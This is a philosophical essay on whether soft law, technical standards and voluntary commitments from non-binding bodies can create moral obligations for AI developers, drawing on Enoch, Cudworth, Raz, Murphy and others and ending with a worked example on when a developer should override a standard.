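# Whether Non-Binding Bodies Can Create Moral Obligations: Soft Law, Standards and the Duties of AI Developers

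## What it means to create an obligation or only to record one

In September 2026, executives of six technology companies signed a one-page accord with US President Donald Trump on how they would control and audit their most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* that the accord is not legally enforceable, yet Trump called it "morally binding".

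Many organisations issue rules that no law requires anyone to follow. International organisations adopt declarations and guidelines, professional societies publish codes of conduct, committees of engineers write technical standards, and companies sign joint commitments. People who break these rules are often criticised as if they had done something morally wrong. Whether they deserve it depends on whether a body with no legal power can change what others morally owe, or can only put into words what they owed already. If it can only record existing duties, those duties apply even to people who refuse to sign the rule, and they remain after the rule is withdrawn. AI developers, the companies that train and release large AI models, face this question in practice because many of the rules on how to test and secure such models come from bodies that cannot enforce them.

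### Bodies without legal power

A *non-binding body* issues rules, standards or recommendations without legal power to require compliance. Most international organisations lack the power to adopt binding measures, as the legal scholar Dinah Shelton explains in *Soft Law* (2008). The United Nations Security Council is one of the few that have it. The General Assembly does not, so its texts are recommendations whether it calls them declarations, guidelines or charters. Shelton also points out that the same text can be binding for some and not for others. For example, a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights binds only the states that took part in the case. A body may therefore be non-binding for one addressee but have legal power over another.

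These rules are called *soft law*. According to Shelton, the term has no accepted definition, but lawyers usually use it for any written international instrument, other than a treaty, that contains principles, standards or other statements of expected behaviour. Some scholars also use it for vaguely worded clauses in treaties. Shelton thinks practice supports this use better, but follows the common one for convenience. Companies and national agencies write many of the rules for AI developers, so a slightly wider definition is needed here. Soft law will mean norms that a body formally issues or agrees to and that expressly do not impose legal obligations. A *pronouncement* is any single standard, code, recommendation or joint commitment from a non-binding body.

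AI developers get such rules from three sources. A developer may write its own *voluntary safety framework*, a published account of how it will test, secure and, if necessary, hold back its models. Several developers may sign a joint commitment, as they did at the White House. Standards bodies write rules for the whole industry. These bodies include the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that does not regulate AI companies, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards institutes.

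It matters who issues a document and who is expected to follow it. A company can discipline an engineer who ignores its framework, but it wrote the framework and can usually rewrite it. Companies that sign a joint commitment give their word to each other and perhaps to the public, which looks much like promising. A standards body addresses firms that may never have agreed to anything. If developers have obligations in all three cases, we have no reason to expect the same explanation for each, and an argument about signatories does not automatically apply to a company that only received a recommendation.

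### What someone really owes

*Moral obligation* means what someone really owes others, as distinct from what a law, club or custom requires. The two often coincide, but a legal system can impose duties that have no moral force or are even wicked, and people owe each other many things that no court would enforce.

With any rule-governed practice, a person can accept that the practice counts something as a reason to act and still ask whether they have any real reason to do it. In the examples the legal philosopher David Enoch gives in *Reason-Giving and the Law*, the rules of chess give a player a chess-reason not to move the king into check, etiquette supplies etiquette-reasons, and a code of machismo honour gives a man an honour-reason to challenge his rival to a duel. Enoch holds that legal reasons are no different in this respect. He compares the phrase "legal reason" to "imaginary friend",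 since having an imaginary friend does not mean having a friend. Likewise, a developer's departure from a standard does not settle whether the developer has wronged anyone.

Public pressure is also different from obligation. Outlook India, in *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*, explained the President's phrase as meaning a public commitment backed by political and reputational pressure. That may be a fair description of how the accord will work, if it works. But companies can be under heavy pressure to do things they have no obligation to do, and they can have obligations even when nobody is pressing them.

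### Three ways to give someone a reason

A pronouncement can make a moral difference only through some mechanism. Enoch distinguishes three ways one person can give another a reason to act, and gives an everyday example of each.

A non-binding body is *recording* when it points out a reason or duty that already existed. Enoch calls the corresponding act between individuals "purely epistemic" reason-giving. It changes what a person knows or notices, but not the reasons he has. For example, someone has half decided to tell a colleague exactly what he thinks of him, and a friend urges him not to because the scene would harm the intellectual atmosphere of the department. The friend has, in a sense, given him a reason, but it is one he already had and had overlooked, perhaps because he was furious.

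When a grocer raises the price of milk, she gives her customers a new reason to buy less of it. She does this by changing the facts to which their general reason to save money applies. Similarly, a pedestrian who steps into the road gives an approaching driver a reason to stop, because the driver already had reason to stop if anybody started to cross. This is *triggering*, which means changing the facts so that a general duty someone already had now requires a particular act.

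In the last example, Enoch has written a mediocre paper on a topic that "you", his reader, do not much care about. You have no reason to read the draft until he asks you to look at it, and then you do. The request itself seems to create the reason, since he has not told you about a reason you already had or changed your circumstances as the grocer changed her customers'. Enoch calls this *robust* reason-giving. A person attempts it when he intends to give someone a reason and communicates that intention, intends the other person to recognise it, and intends the reason to depend on that recognition. This is the closest match to what people mean when they say that a body has *created* an obligation.

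Enoch varies the case to show how easily triggering can be mistaken for robust reason-giving. In this version, you don't care about his requests, but you notice that the head of department overheard this one and thinks you should comply, so you read the draft to keep her happy. You have done what he asked because he asked, but his request has worked as an incentive rather than as a request. A good deal of compliance with standards could be like this. If an insurer charges more to cover developers that ignore a standard, a developer gains a reason to comply whether or not it thinks the standards body deserves any attention.

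Two cautions apply to the scheme. First, Enoch concludes that robust reason-giving is a special case of triggering, because a request gives you a reason only if you already had some general reason to do as the person asks, within limits. On his view, then, "creating" an obligation means making one by an act whose whole point is to make it, and this always depends on a reason that already existed. Second, Enoch discusses reasons and deliberately sets obligations aside. A reason only counts in favour of doing something, so a person who disregards one may be foolish or ungenerous without wronging anybody, whereas breaking an obligation without excuse does wrong somebody. Enoch suspects that an account of reasons would bring us close to an account of authority. He may be right, but a standards body could still give a developer a reason to do something without obliging it to do so.

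### The removal test

Suppose a standards body recommends that every developer obtain an independent evaluation before releasing any model above a stated capability level. Three developers have models above that level. Developer A has endorsed the standard. Developers B and C have not, but C already uses a different method that is equally safe.

We can test what a body's recommendation has done by imagining that the facts about risk are the same but the recommendation was never made. If the developer would still owe the same, the body has only recorded a duty, but if the developer would owe less, the body has triggered or created one.

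The condition about risk is needed because standards bodies tend to issue recommendations when a danger has grown. If a recommendation follows a series of accidents, developers may well owe more after it than they did a year earlier, but the accidents might explain the whole difference.

Asking whether an obligation would exist without the pronouncement does not by itself separate triggering from creating, since the pronouncement makes a difference in both cases. A further test is whether the obligation would remain if the pronouncement's effects on the world had come about in some other way. This test draws on Enoch's point that "If you don't do it, I will kill you" and "If you don't do it, that man will kill you" give the listener the same reason to act. The first speaker's intention to supply a reason adds nothing. Suppose a standard leads several firms of evaluators to set up in business,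 so that a thorough outside evaluation, previously unobtainable, now takes two weeks. A developer that skips it may be acting unreasonably where last year it was not, but it would be acting just as unreasonably if the firms had set up for reasons of their own, so the standard only triggered the obligation. An obligation is a candidate for one that the body created by its say-so only if it would disappear when the same effects came about another way.

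The test requires a moral judgment about two situations, not a measurement, and people can disagree about it. If every developer began to commission independent evaluations in the month after the recommendation, that would show that the recommendation had influence, but not that it had created an obligation. The developers might all be acting from prudence, copying each other, or belatedly doing what they had been obliged to do for years.

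### The duty that comes before any pronouncement

Applying the test requires some view of what developers would owe if nobody had issued any standards or statements. At a minimum, they have the *prior safety duty*, which is the same moral duty that builders and drivers have not to expose others to unreasonable risk. The signatories of the White House accord seem to take this duty for granted. In a passage that Republic World quoted in *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, they wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Hardly anyone would infer that a company that didn't sign may develop its technology unsafely, so that sentence, at least, seems to record an obligation rather than create one.

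The duty not to impose unreasonable risk doesn't specify which risks are unreasonable. How much risk a developer may impose depends on how likely and how bad the harm is, what the model is good for, what precautions cost, and whether the people at risk are the ones who benefit. Careful people who agree on all of that can still disagree about whether two weeks of testing is enough or whether the company's own staff may do it. The duty rules out releasing a dangerous model with no testing, but it is far too general to settle the details that a standards committee argues over.

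In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), Benjamin Lange draws on the law of trustees and agents to explain what developers owe and why. Lange argues that developers of AI assistants can have a fiduciary relationship to their users, like that of a trustee to a beneficiary. Developers have discretionary control over interests central to a user's welfare, such as mental health and the capacity to make decisions. Users cannot adequately protect themselves against how developers exercise that control, and they come to rely on an assistant as they return to it over weeks and months. These features alone are not enough, Lange says, since employers have discretionary control over important interests of their employees without being fiduciaries. The deciding factor is an express or implied undertaking to act in the other person's interest. A developer gives one by designing an assistant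 that presents itself as attentive and concerned for the user, which invites the user to rely on it.

Four duties follow:

- Loyalty forbids the developer to put its own interests above the user's.
- Care requires competent and informed judgment, which includes finding out what the developer could find out.
- Good faith limits the purposes for which the developer may alter the system.
- Candour requires it to tell users the material facts.

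A developer can breach these duties without harming anyone. Lange gives the example of a trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits. She is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because she made the decision under a conflict of interest.

If Lange is right, developers have fairly definite obligations that no standards body issued and that they cannot simply disclaim in their terms of service. He acknowledges that the foundations of his account are contested. Some scholars hold that fiduciary duties are only the contract terms the parties would have agreed to had they bargained, and critics of earlier proposals to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries worried that the label would crowd out stronger measures. The account is also of limited use for dangerous models, because the duties Lange derives are owed to users who return to a hosted assistant over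 time. A hospital whose computers an AI system breaks into may never have been the developer's customer, so what the developer owes the hospital has to come from the prior safety duty.

Even where the fiduciary account applies, it remains vague. The duty of care requires only what is reasonable, and Lange concedes that people will dispute what that means. He answers that a developer that considers some form of monitoring too costly should submit that claim to reviewers who have no commercial relationship with it, can see its training data and cost models, and may publish what they find. A developer that makes the claim without submitting it to such review has not met the standard. Lange is discussing the monitoring of slow harms to users, not tests for dangerous capabilities before release, but his underlying reason, that a company is a poor judge of whether its own precautions suffice, extends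 naturally to those tests.

That thought is relevant to all three developers. If B has hardly tested its model and releasing it would put people at unreasonable risk, B must not release it even without the standard, so on this point the body has only recorded B's existing duty. It is less clear that, before the body recommended an evaluation by *outsiders*, B had a duty to get one. An argument like Lange's might show that it did. Otherwise, the standard has added the requirement of independence, if it binds B at all.

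In A's case, we can imagine removing either the standard or A's endorsement of it. If removing only the endorsement would end A's obligation, then A's own act accounts for the obligation, and the standards body only supplied the text that A endorsed.

C is the hardest case for anyone who thinks that standards bind. The example stipulates that C's method is equally safe, so C already meets the prior safety duty, though outsiders would be right not to take its word for that. If C still owes the world an independent evaluation, that duty must come from the recommendation itself or from something other people have done in response to it, not from the risk its model poses.

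## Whether anyone's say-so can create a moral obligation

Unless a body can make something obligatory by saying that it must happen, the recommendation itself cannot oblige Developer C, whose own method is equally safe, to get an outside evaluation. The English philosopher Ralph Cudworth (1617–1688) argued influentially that nobody can create an obligation this way unless another is already in place. He had practical reasons to care, because the Calvinists of his day held that people could learn God's will only from revelation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ralph Cudworth*, rival factions with their own revelations had nobody to mediate between them and often turned to violence.

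### Cudworth's argument

Cudworth was attacking voluntarism, the view that obligations come from the commands or decisions of someone such as God or, for Thomas Hobbes, a sovereign. In *Cudworth and Normative Explanations*, Schroeder (2005) sets out the argument as it applies to God. Voluntarists hold that if God commands you to love your neighbour, you ought to do so. But if Schroeder commands you to bring him his slippers, that doesn't oblige you to do it. God's commands must therefore have an authority that Schroeder's lack. This authority seems to consist in the fact that you ought to do what God commands, and God could not have made that true by commanding it.

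The same reasoning applies to any commander:

1. Some people's commands create obligations and other people's don't.
2. A command creates an obligation only when the commander has authority over the person who receives it.
3. To have authority over people is for them to be under an obligation to do what you command.
4. So a command creates an obligation only for people who were already under an obligation to obey the commander.
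5. A commander cannot create the obligation to obey by commanding obedience. If people had no such obligation before, this command doesn't oblige them either, and if they had one, the command adds nothing.
6. So the obligation to obey must come from somewhere other than the commander's commands, and every obligation those commands create depends on it.

A second commander could order people to obey the first, but we would then need a reason to obey the second. Cudworth thought that if a ruler made a law requiring people to obey him, everyone "would think such a law ridiculous and absurd". A standards committee could open its document with a clause requiring all developers to follow the rest of it. But if C had no obligation to follow the document, it has no obligation to follow the clause.

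Commands can still create particular duties. A soldier with a general duty to obey an officer may acquire a dozen in a morning. The problem for voluntarists is that they try to derive *all* obligations from commands, and they can't derive the duty to obey that way. Someone who thinks standards bodies can oblige developers need only claim that some pronouncements oblige some developers, which is compatible with Cudworth's argument. But they must identify the earlier obligation on which the new one depends. Few people would recognise a principle that developers ought to do what AI standards bodies recommend, and it is hard to say when a developer who never joined any such body would have come under it.

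There is also reason to suspect that the argument proves too much. Schroeder points out that it works equally well against any theory that gives one general explanation of why people ought to do things. Suppose someone holds that we ought to do whatever would produce the most good. Most relations between a person and an action don't create obligations. For example, you aren't obliged to do something because you are exactly 30 miles south of a piece of paper on which someone has written the action in Sanskrit. By the same argument, then, producing the most good must have a special authority. That authority seems to consist in an obligation to do whatever produces the most good, which the theory can't explain without going in a circle. The same goes for theories based on self-interest or on a hypothetical contract. Cudworth and his eighteenth-century follower Richard Price could accept this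 result because they did not believe in completely general theories, but anyone who does has to find the mistake in the argument.

### Two readings of "you ought to do what the body says"

Schroeder looks for it in the statement of authority. "If the body says to do X, you ought to do X" has two readings, which Enoch distinguishes by how much of the sentence the word "ought" governs:

- *Narrow scope:* if the body says to do X, then you ought to do X.
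- *Wide scope:* you ought to do the following: X, if the body says to do X.

If R stands for "the body says to do X" and O for "you ought to", the narrow reading is R → O(X) and the wide reading is O(R → X).

On the narrow reading, you may have no obligations at all until the body speaks. The conditional could be true even if nobody had ever issued a command and nobody ought to do anything. On the wide reading, you already have an obligation before the body speaks, and its pronouncement only determines what you must do to fulfil it. This is what Cudworth meant by an "antecedent obligation to obedience".

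The difference between God's commands and Schroeder's supports only the narrow reading, that when God commands something, people ought to do it. Step 3 of the argument requires the wide reading, that there was already an obligation to obey God. Voluntarists can accept the narrow reading and deny the wide one. Schroeder says that, taken at face value, the argument depends on a "blatant equivocation" between the two.

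But he found that most philosophers who find the argument compelling still do after he shows them the ambiguity. He thinks they share an unstated theory of explanation, which he calls the Standard Model. According to this model, whenever some fact makes it true that you ought to do X, the reason is that doing X is a way of doing something else you already ought to do. For example, a driver ought to stop for a pedestrian because stopping is a way to avoid hitting people, which the driver already ought to do. If every explanation of an obligation has this form, then a true narrow-scope conditional is always explained by a wide-scope obligation or something similar, and Cudworth's argument succeeds.

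Schroeder's alternative is the Constitutive Model, in which the explanation ends with what it *is* to have an obligation. If being obliged to do something just is being commanded by God to do it, we don't need a further obligation to obey God, just as we don't need a further law of geometry to explain why a flat figure with three straight sides is a triangle. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Explaining the Reasons We Share*, a review of his collected essays, Schroeder holds that such an explanation is complete only if it analyses basic moral notions in non-moral terms. But many philosophers think no such analysis is possible.

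### Why the constitutive reply does not help a standards body

Enoch accepts that the Constitutive Model is coherent and asks whether it could explain how an ordinary request gives someone a reason. If it did, having a reason to read his draft would consist in his having asked you to. Enoch finds this "utterly implausible". Someone who believes that God made the universe might believe that obligation just is God's command, but nobody's requests have a comparable status. Requests also create reasons only sometimes. A stranger who asked you to read her draft might give you no reason to do so, which would be odd if having a reason consisted in being asked.

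The same problem applies to a standards body. An obligation to get an independent evaluation cannot consist in a committee's having recommended one, since people had many kinds of obligations long before committees existed. The legal philosopher John Gardner suggested to Enoch that what a request can still do is clearer in a practical argument with a general premise ("Do what colleagues ask, within limits"), a particular premise ("A colleague has asked me to read this draft") and a conclusion about what to do. A request changes the particular premise. Under the Constitutive Model, an act could supply a new general premise, but Enoch thinks neither requests nor laws can do that. A standards body can supply the particular premise that it has recommended an evaluation, but not the general premise that developers ought to follow its recommendations.

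The Constitutive Model does apply inside a practice. Enoch suggests that having a legal reason to do something may simply consist in the constitution requiring it, with no earlier legal rule that says to obey the constitution. Similarly, a committee that defines conformity can make C's model non-conforming overnight. This changes C's standing under the standard, but leaves open whether C has any real reason to care, as with the chess player and the duellist.

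The gap in Enoch's case is his assumption that only the Standard Model and the Constitutive Model can explain a conditional like "If I ask you to read the draft, you have a reason to". Schroeder proposed this as a conjecture, and Enoch says he has no argument for it. He can't think of a third model, and he reports that Schroeder couldn't either. So his conclusion that say-so always depends on an earlier reason rests partly on the fact that nobody has found another explanation.

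### Requests as a special kind of triggering

If the Constitutive Model fails for requests, then on Enoch's view a request must trigger a reason that was there before. A rise in the price of milk can also do this, but a request differs because the speaker intends the request itself to supply the reason. The attempt succeeds only if the listener recognises this intention and gives it an appropriate role in deciding what to do, and only if the listener has an independent reason to do as the speaker intends.

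Enoch borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund to show that intentions alone are not enough. A brutal dictator's young son "orders" you to do something. The boy has no authority, even under his father's rules, but if you refuse, his father will fly into a rage and brutalise innocent people. You now have a reason, and probably an obligation, to do what the boy says, and he intended to give you that reason. Enoch denies that the boy gave it to you robustly, because you already had reason to prevent harm to innocent people, and the boy has changed the situation so that obeying him is how you prevent it.

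A standards body can be in the boy's position without bad intentions. A committee with no expertise might recommend a pointless test, intending to give developers a reason to run it. It might succeed only because nervous customers cancel their contracts with any developer that skips the test.

Some philosophers reject Enoch's account because they think it admits too much. Suppose the dictator's son wants people to obey because he said so, and they recognise this. While his father is in power, they also have a standing reason to do whatever the son says, because that is the only way to protect the father's victims. Enoch replies that there is no general reason to do as the child commands, only a reason to prevent disasters. That seems right, but then the speaker's intentions don't separate real requests from cases like this one. Enoch's requirement that the intention play an "appropriate"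 role doesn't specify which standing reasons are of the right kind.

Threats raise a similar difficulty. Enoch points out that a robber's threat succeeds completely if the victim treats it merely as information about what will happen, whereas a request fails in part if the listener treats it merely as an incentive. This distinguishes requests from the threats of robbers who only want money, but it is less clear what to say about a gangster who wants shopkeepers to close early *because he told them to* and punishes any who seem merely frightened. He has the intentions of someone making a request, and the shopkeepers have excellent reason to humour him. Yet we don't want to say that he has given them a reason in the way a colleague does. He differs from the colleague because nobody owes him deference, not because of his intentions.

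Another objection is that asking people to believe a paper is good doesn't give them a reason to believe it, although asking them to read the paper can give them a reason to read it. Anyone who holds that robust reason-giving is only triggering with certain intentions should be able to explain this difference. Enoch could answer that we have no standing reason to believe what others ask us to believe. This answer fits both cases, but a critic might say it only restates the difference between them.

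Critics who press these objections think that requests and promises create reasons directly, without relying on a reason that already existed. That may better describe what it is like to receive a request, but it doesn't explain why a colleague's request creates a reason when a stranger's or a gangster's doesn't. We need that explanation for standards bodies, because their standing to make requests is what is in doubt.

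### Whether a power exists because it would be good to have it

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used the idea of a *normative power* to seek to explain why some people's acts change what is owed and others' don't. A normative power is an ability to change what people owe by an act done in order to change it, such as promising. Many acts change what people owe without exercising such a power. Someone who moves house or assaults a neighbour changes their own legal duties, but the reason we attach duties to assault is not that it gives people a useful way to acquire them. Signing a will is different, since its whole purpose is to change who is entitled to what. On Raz's definition, an act exercises a normative power only if we recognise its effect because it is desirable for people to be able to bring about that effect by such acts when they want to.

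A statute already gives people the power to make a will, so the definition only helps to classify the act. Raz went further and applied the same test where no social rule exists. On his view, people have such a power if it would be good for them to have it. Promises bind, he wrote, because "it is desirable to make it possible for people to bind themselves".

This reasoning would be very convenient for standards bodies. Suppose it would be good if an expert committee could oblige all developers to get independent evaluations, because accidents would become rarer and no company could gain by cutting its tests short. By Raz's test, the committee would then have that power over C, even though C never agreed and no legislature was involved. One could object that the power is undesirable on balance, perhaps because the biggest companies would soon dominate the committee, but C's obligation would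 still depend entirely on whether it would be good for the committee to be able to impose one.

Liam Murphy, in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise* (2025), rejects this form of inference altogether, because the fact that something would be good if it were true is not normally evidence that it is true. When Donald Regan made this complaint, Raz replied that if there is a duty to give to charity, people will give, and since it is good that they give, we may conclude, other things being equal, that the duty exists. Murphy answers that people give because they *believe* they have a duty, and they may believe this whether or not the duty exists. Even if real duties did reliably lead people to give, this would show at most that it would be good if there were a duty to give.

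Murphy thinks Raz goes wrong by treating morality as if a sensible legislator had enacted it. Legislators have to ask what would happen if everyone followed a proposed rule, because they are deciding whether to enforce it. But when a person is deciding whether to follow a rule that hardly anyone else follows, the benefits of general compliance may not exist, and following it alone may achieve nothing or do harm.

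Murphy imagines two farmers, Bert and Kurt, who agree on a Sunday that Kurt will help Bert on Monday and Bert will help Kurt on Tuesday. That evening Kurt learns that his nephew can help on Tuesday after all, and calls off the deal. Bert has made no other plans and turned down no other help, so he is no worse off than he was that morning. If we look only at these two men, it isn't desirable that Kurt be bound. We can find it desirable only by considering how society benefits when people generally keep their promises, which is the sort of consideration that belongs to a legislator.

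Murphy accepts that people can acquire obligations by what they do to one another. He uses an example from the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick, in which Macdonald lowers a rope from a cliff to Jones as the tide comes in. Jones could have escaped along the beach, but waits for the rope. Macdonald must now hold on to it, because letting go would cause Jones great harm that he would otherwise have avoided. We reach this conclusion from Jones's interest in not drowning and from what Macdonald has done, without arguing that it would be good if Macdonald had an obligation. A developer could put itself in Macdonald's position by assuring a hospital that its model cannot break into the hospital's systems, if the hospital then reasonably drops a protection it would have kept. But if the hospital drops the protection because a standard exists and the hospital assumes that everyone follows it, C is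 not in Macdonald's position, because C did nothing to encourage that assumption.

Raz's inference has a stronger defence than the charity example. Thomas Nagel, developing an idea of Frances Kamm's, argued that it is in itself better for people to be inviolable, meaning that others may not use them even for good ends, and that this can count as a reason to think they *are* inviolable. Others argue that a power to promise is part of being an autonomous person. Murphy thinks both arguments are about the moral status people in fact have, and that people could be autonomous without being able to bind their future selves. If he is wrong about this, individuals may well be able to bind themselves without any social rule, but it would not follow that a committee can bind others. A committee has no inviolability or personal autonomy to protect, and a power to impose obligations on people who have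 not agreed to them would limit those people's autonomy.

### What social rules leave to a non-binding body

Murphy accepts that the rules of clubs, universities and legal systems confer powers. A dean can suspend students for protesting in the library if the student conduct rules allow it, even if it would be better for a faculty committee to decide. This power need not seem mysterious, since it consists in what the rules provide.

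A non-binding body can have plenty of power in this sense. If its members accept rules that let it expel them or withdraw a certificate, it can really change a member's standing in the organisation by using them. In Murphy's view, however, a rule does not become a moral rule merely because it would be good for people to follow it, even if the rule is just and useful. A valuable practice gives us reason to welcome it, support it rather than undermine it, and perhaps call people to account when they break its rules. He leaves open exactly what individuals owe to such practices.

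C's case depends on this point. If a system of independent evaluations would be valuable and C's refusal would weaken it, C may have a reason to take part regardless of the risk from its own model. That reason would come from the system's value and C's effect on it, so it would be weak if the system is hardly used or C's refusal makes no difference. It would also be narrower than a duty to obey the committee, because it would not cover everything the committee might recommend.

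### Developers who commit themselves

Because Developer A has endorsed the standard, a middle position between the sceptics and the believers in authority is relevant. Jiménez (2025), in *Legality and Commitment*, assumes for the sake of argument that the sceptics are right that law does not by itself change what people have reason to do. A law might require every adult to touch their nose three times each morning. If nobody will enforce it, Jiménez finds it implausible that people have a reason to obey merely because it is the law, even where the legal system is otherwise in good order. But many citizens and officials believe that the law as such gives them reasons, and he asks whether they must be mistaken.

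Jiménez argues that they can be right if they have committed themselves to the law. A commitment is a decision meant to govern one's own future conduct. If you commit yourself to building a treehouse for your son, you gain a reason to buy timber, even if you never told him about it. The commitment must be permissible, but it need not be the best one available. He explains this by the value of autonomy, since leading your own life includes being able to take on projects that then give you reasons to act. A person committed to a legal system as a whole has a reason to follow its particular rules, including some they have never read, just as people can bind themselves to a contract without reading the small print.

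A developer that commits to following a standards body's recommendations could acquire reasons in the same way. A would then have a reason to get an independent evaluation because the body recommended it, not only because its model might be dangerous. B and C would have no such reason. Jiménez accepts that law likewise gives reasons of this kind to some people and not to others.

Such reasons may be much weaker than obligations. As Jiménez defines them, commitments require no communication and no acceptance by anyone else. Failing to act on a commitment does not in itself wrong a third party, and a person can give one up without anyone's permission, though doing so may be wrong on other grounds. Jiménez takes no position on whether the resulting reasons are moral. If A's endorsement were a private commitment of this kind, A could abandon it the week before a release without wronging anyone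 by that alone. Anyone who thinks A would be wronging somebody must suppose that A did something more, such as make a promise or invite others to rely on the endorsement.

It is also unclear whether companies can make commitments in Jiménez's sense. His explanation depends on the importance of shaping one's own life, and a company has no life to shape. Perhaps its directors and engineers have committed themselves, but they may leave, and their successors won't have made the same commitment.

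Raz and Jiménez both use the thought that it would be good if a rule made a difference, but Jiménez makes better use of it. Law doesn't give you reasons just because it would be good if it did. But you can make it give you reasons by committing yourself to it, and the good this would do is a reason to commit. This argument may seem weak for a large state, where one citizen's commitment does little more to sustain the legal system than one citizen's obedience. It looks stronger for AI developers. When only a handful of companies train the most capable models, one company's commitment could determine whether evaluators find it worth setting up in business. Even so, the argument would show only that B and C have a reason to commit themselves, not that they are already bound.

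Laura Valentini's theory might apply directly to B and C. In her view, as Jiménez describes it, we should respect other people's agency, and therefore the commitments they have genuinely and permissibly made, so long as this doesn't burden us too much. If enough people are committed to a rule, others can owe them compliance. Jiménez objects that a modern legal system contains far too many rules for its citizens to know them, so it is hard to see how respect for those citizens could require anyone to follow rules those citizens have never heard of. This objection has less force against a short technical standard, because the people committed to it may well have written it. Jiménez also worries that a commitment that binds the person who made it may not bind anyone else, and this applies to laws and technical standards alike. C can respect the engineers who believe in independent evaluation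 by not mocking or obstructing them. Showing that C must also buy an evaluation would take further argument.

### Whether legislatures are any better placed

These arguments also apply to bodies that have legal power. Cudworth was discussing laws, and he concluded that the obligation to obey them is "older than all laws". If a parliament enacted the committee's recommendation word for word, we could still ask why C ought to obey parliament, and we could not answer by citing another statute.

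Enoch draws the same conclusion about law in general. He thinks it obvious that corrupt or exceptionally stupid laws sometimes give people no reason to obey. Decent laws often do give reasons, but in different ways. A law may threaten a penalty, help people coordinate, create expectations that it would be wrong to disappoint, or come from a procedure so fair that ignoring the result would be unfair. In each case, the law triggers a reason people already had. Of these, only the penalty requires legal power. A committee can help developers coordinate and give the public reason to expect certain precautions, though its recommendation may do so less reliably than a statute that courts enforce.

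Legislatures may find it difficult to give reasons robustly, because Enoch's account requires complicated intentions that an absolute monarch can have but a large assembly may not. He suspects that modern law is too impersonal for this, though he leaves the question open and has no such doubts about a police officer who orders a driver to pull over. A standards committee that drafts by compromise faces the same difficulty. And if its members meant a document only as information about good practice, they did not try to give anyone a reason by issuing it.

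Veronica Rodriguez-Blanco, in *Reasons in Action v Triggering-Reasons*, disputes Enoch's view that law poses no special puzzle here. She argues that the central question is how a rule from outside a person can become part of that person and guide complex activities that last over time. If she is right, an account of triggering leaves out something important about following a rule. But a company's engineers may follow a voluntary standard for years, so her question arises for non-binding bodies too.

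A legislature usually has better answers to Cudworth's question than a committee does. Voters chose its members, and people who disagree about safety can accept its decision as a fair way to settle the matter. Few committees can make that case to a developer who had no part in choosing them. They are more likely to argue that their members understand the dangers better than the developer does.

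## When expert advice changes what a developer ought to do

A committee that understands AI risks better than a developer does can give the developer useful advice, even if nobody elected it. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks why anyone ought to subject their will to someone else's. His answer, the *service conception*, is that authorities are justified by helping people do what they already have reason to do. This is separate from his argument about normative powers, because the question here is whether the developer would act better by following the committee, not whether it would be good for the committee to have authority.

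### Raz's three theses

Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right to*, a critique of the service conception, separates three claims in it:

- *Dependence thesis:* an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. A body that addresses developers should consider the harm a model might do and the cost of testing it, and not, say, its own need for membership fees.
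- *Normal justification thesis:* the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the other would probably comply better with the reasons that apply to her if she accepted the directives as binding and tried to follow them than if she tried to follow those reasons directly.
- *Pre-emption thesis:* an authority's directive is a reason to do what it requires, and it replaces some of the person's other reasons instead of being one more thing to weigh against them.

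Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, illustrate pre-emption with a speed limit. A driver who judges a safe speed for herself will probably do worse over the years than one who keeps to the posted limit. On Raz's view, the limit therefore gives her a reason not to exceed it, and this reason also counts against judging the speed for herself. Whoever set the limit has already taken account of bends and braking distances, so she shouldn't count them again.

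Pre-emption restricts only what people do. Raz says an authority is concerned with how its subjects act, so a company's engineers may go on believing that a test is pointless as long as the company runs it.

The normal justification thesis applies to a particular person and a particular authority, so a standards body could have authority over an inexperienced start-up and none over a company whose staff know more than the committee. Raz adds that acting correctly on the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself. This condition would stop a wise aunt from having authority over whom you marry, but it hardly exempts a developer that is about to release a dangerous model, because strangers bear much of the risk and the company's freedom to decide for itself does not help them.

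The service conception also shows how a standards body can meet Cudworth's demand for an earlier obligation. That obligation can be the developer's existing safety duty, and the body only needs to be a better guide to that duty than the developer's own judgement.

### A hundred release decisions

In an invented example, a developer makes 100 decisions about whether to release a model or hold it back, each with one right answer. The developer's own judgement is right 80 times, and a non-binding body's standard is right 90 times. The developer would therefore make 10 more correct decisions by always following the standard than by ignoring it.

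If a developer weighs the standard against its own judgement, the result depends on how often both are wrong in the same cases. Suppose the standard is right in 90 of 100 cases and the developer in 80, and their mistakes are statistically independent. Then both are right in 72 cases and both are wrong in 2, while the standard alone is right in 18 and the developer alone in 8. Weighing can only make a difference in the 26 cases where they disagree. If the developer follows its own judgement in half of these, chosen at random, it makes 85 correct decisions on average. If it gives the standard enough weight to prevail in every disagreement, it makes 90, but then it is simply following the standard.

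The answer changes if the developer can recognise some of the standard's 10 errors. Each time it overrides a mistaken recommendation it gains one correct decision, and each time it overrides a sound one it loses one:

correct decisions = 90 + mistaken recommendations overridden − sound recommendations overridden

| What the developer does | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Relies on its own judgement | 80 |
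| Overrides the standard in a random half of their disagreements | 85 (average) |
| Overrides the standard 10 times and is right 3 times | 86 |
| Always follows the standard | 90 |
| Overrides the standard 10 times and is right 6 times | 92 |
| Recognises 5 of the standard's errors and overrides only those | 95 |

Overriding the standard therefore reduces mistakes only if the developer is right more than half the time when it does so. In a typical disagreement, the developer has an 8 in 26 chance of being right, or about 31%, so disagreement alone isn't enough reason to override. It needs better evidence that the standard is wrong, for example that the standard was written on the assumption that a model has no internet access and this one does. The developer's certainty counts as evidence only if it has usually been right when it felt certain. If the developer makes all of the standard's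 mistakes plus ten of its own, it should never override, because the standard is right whenever they disagree.

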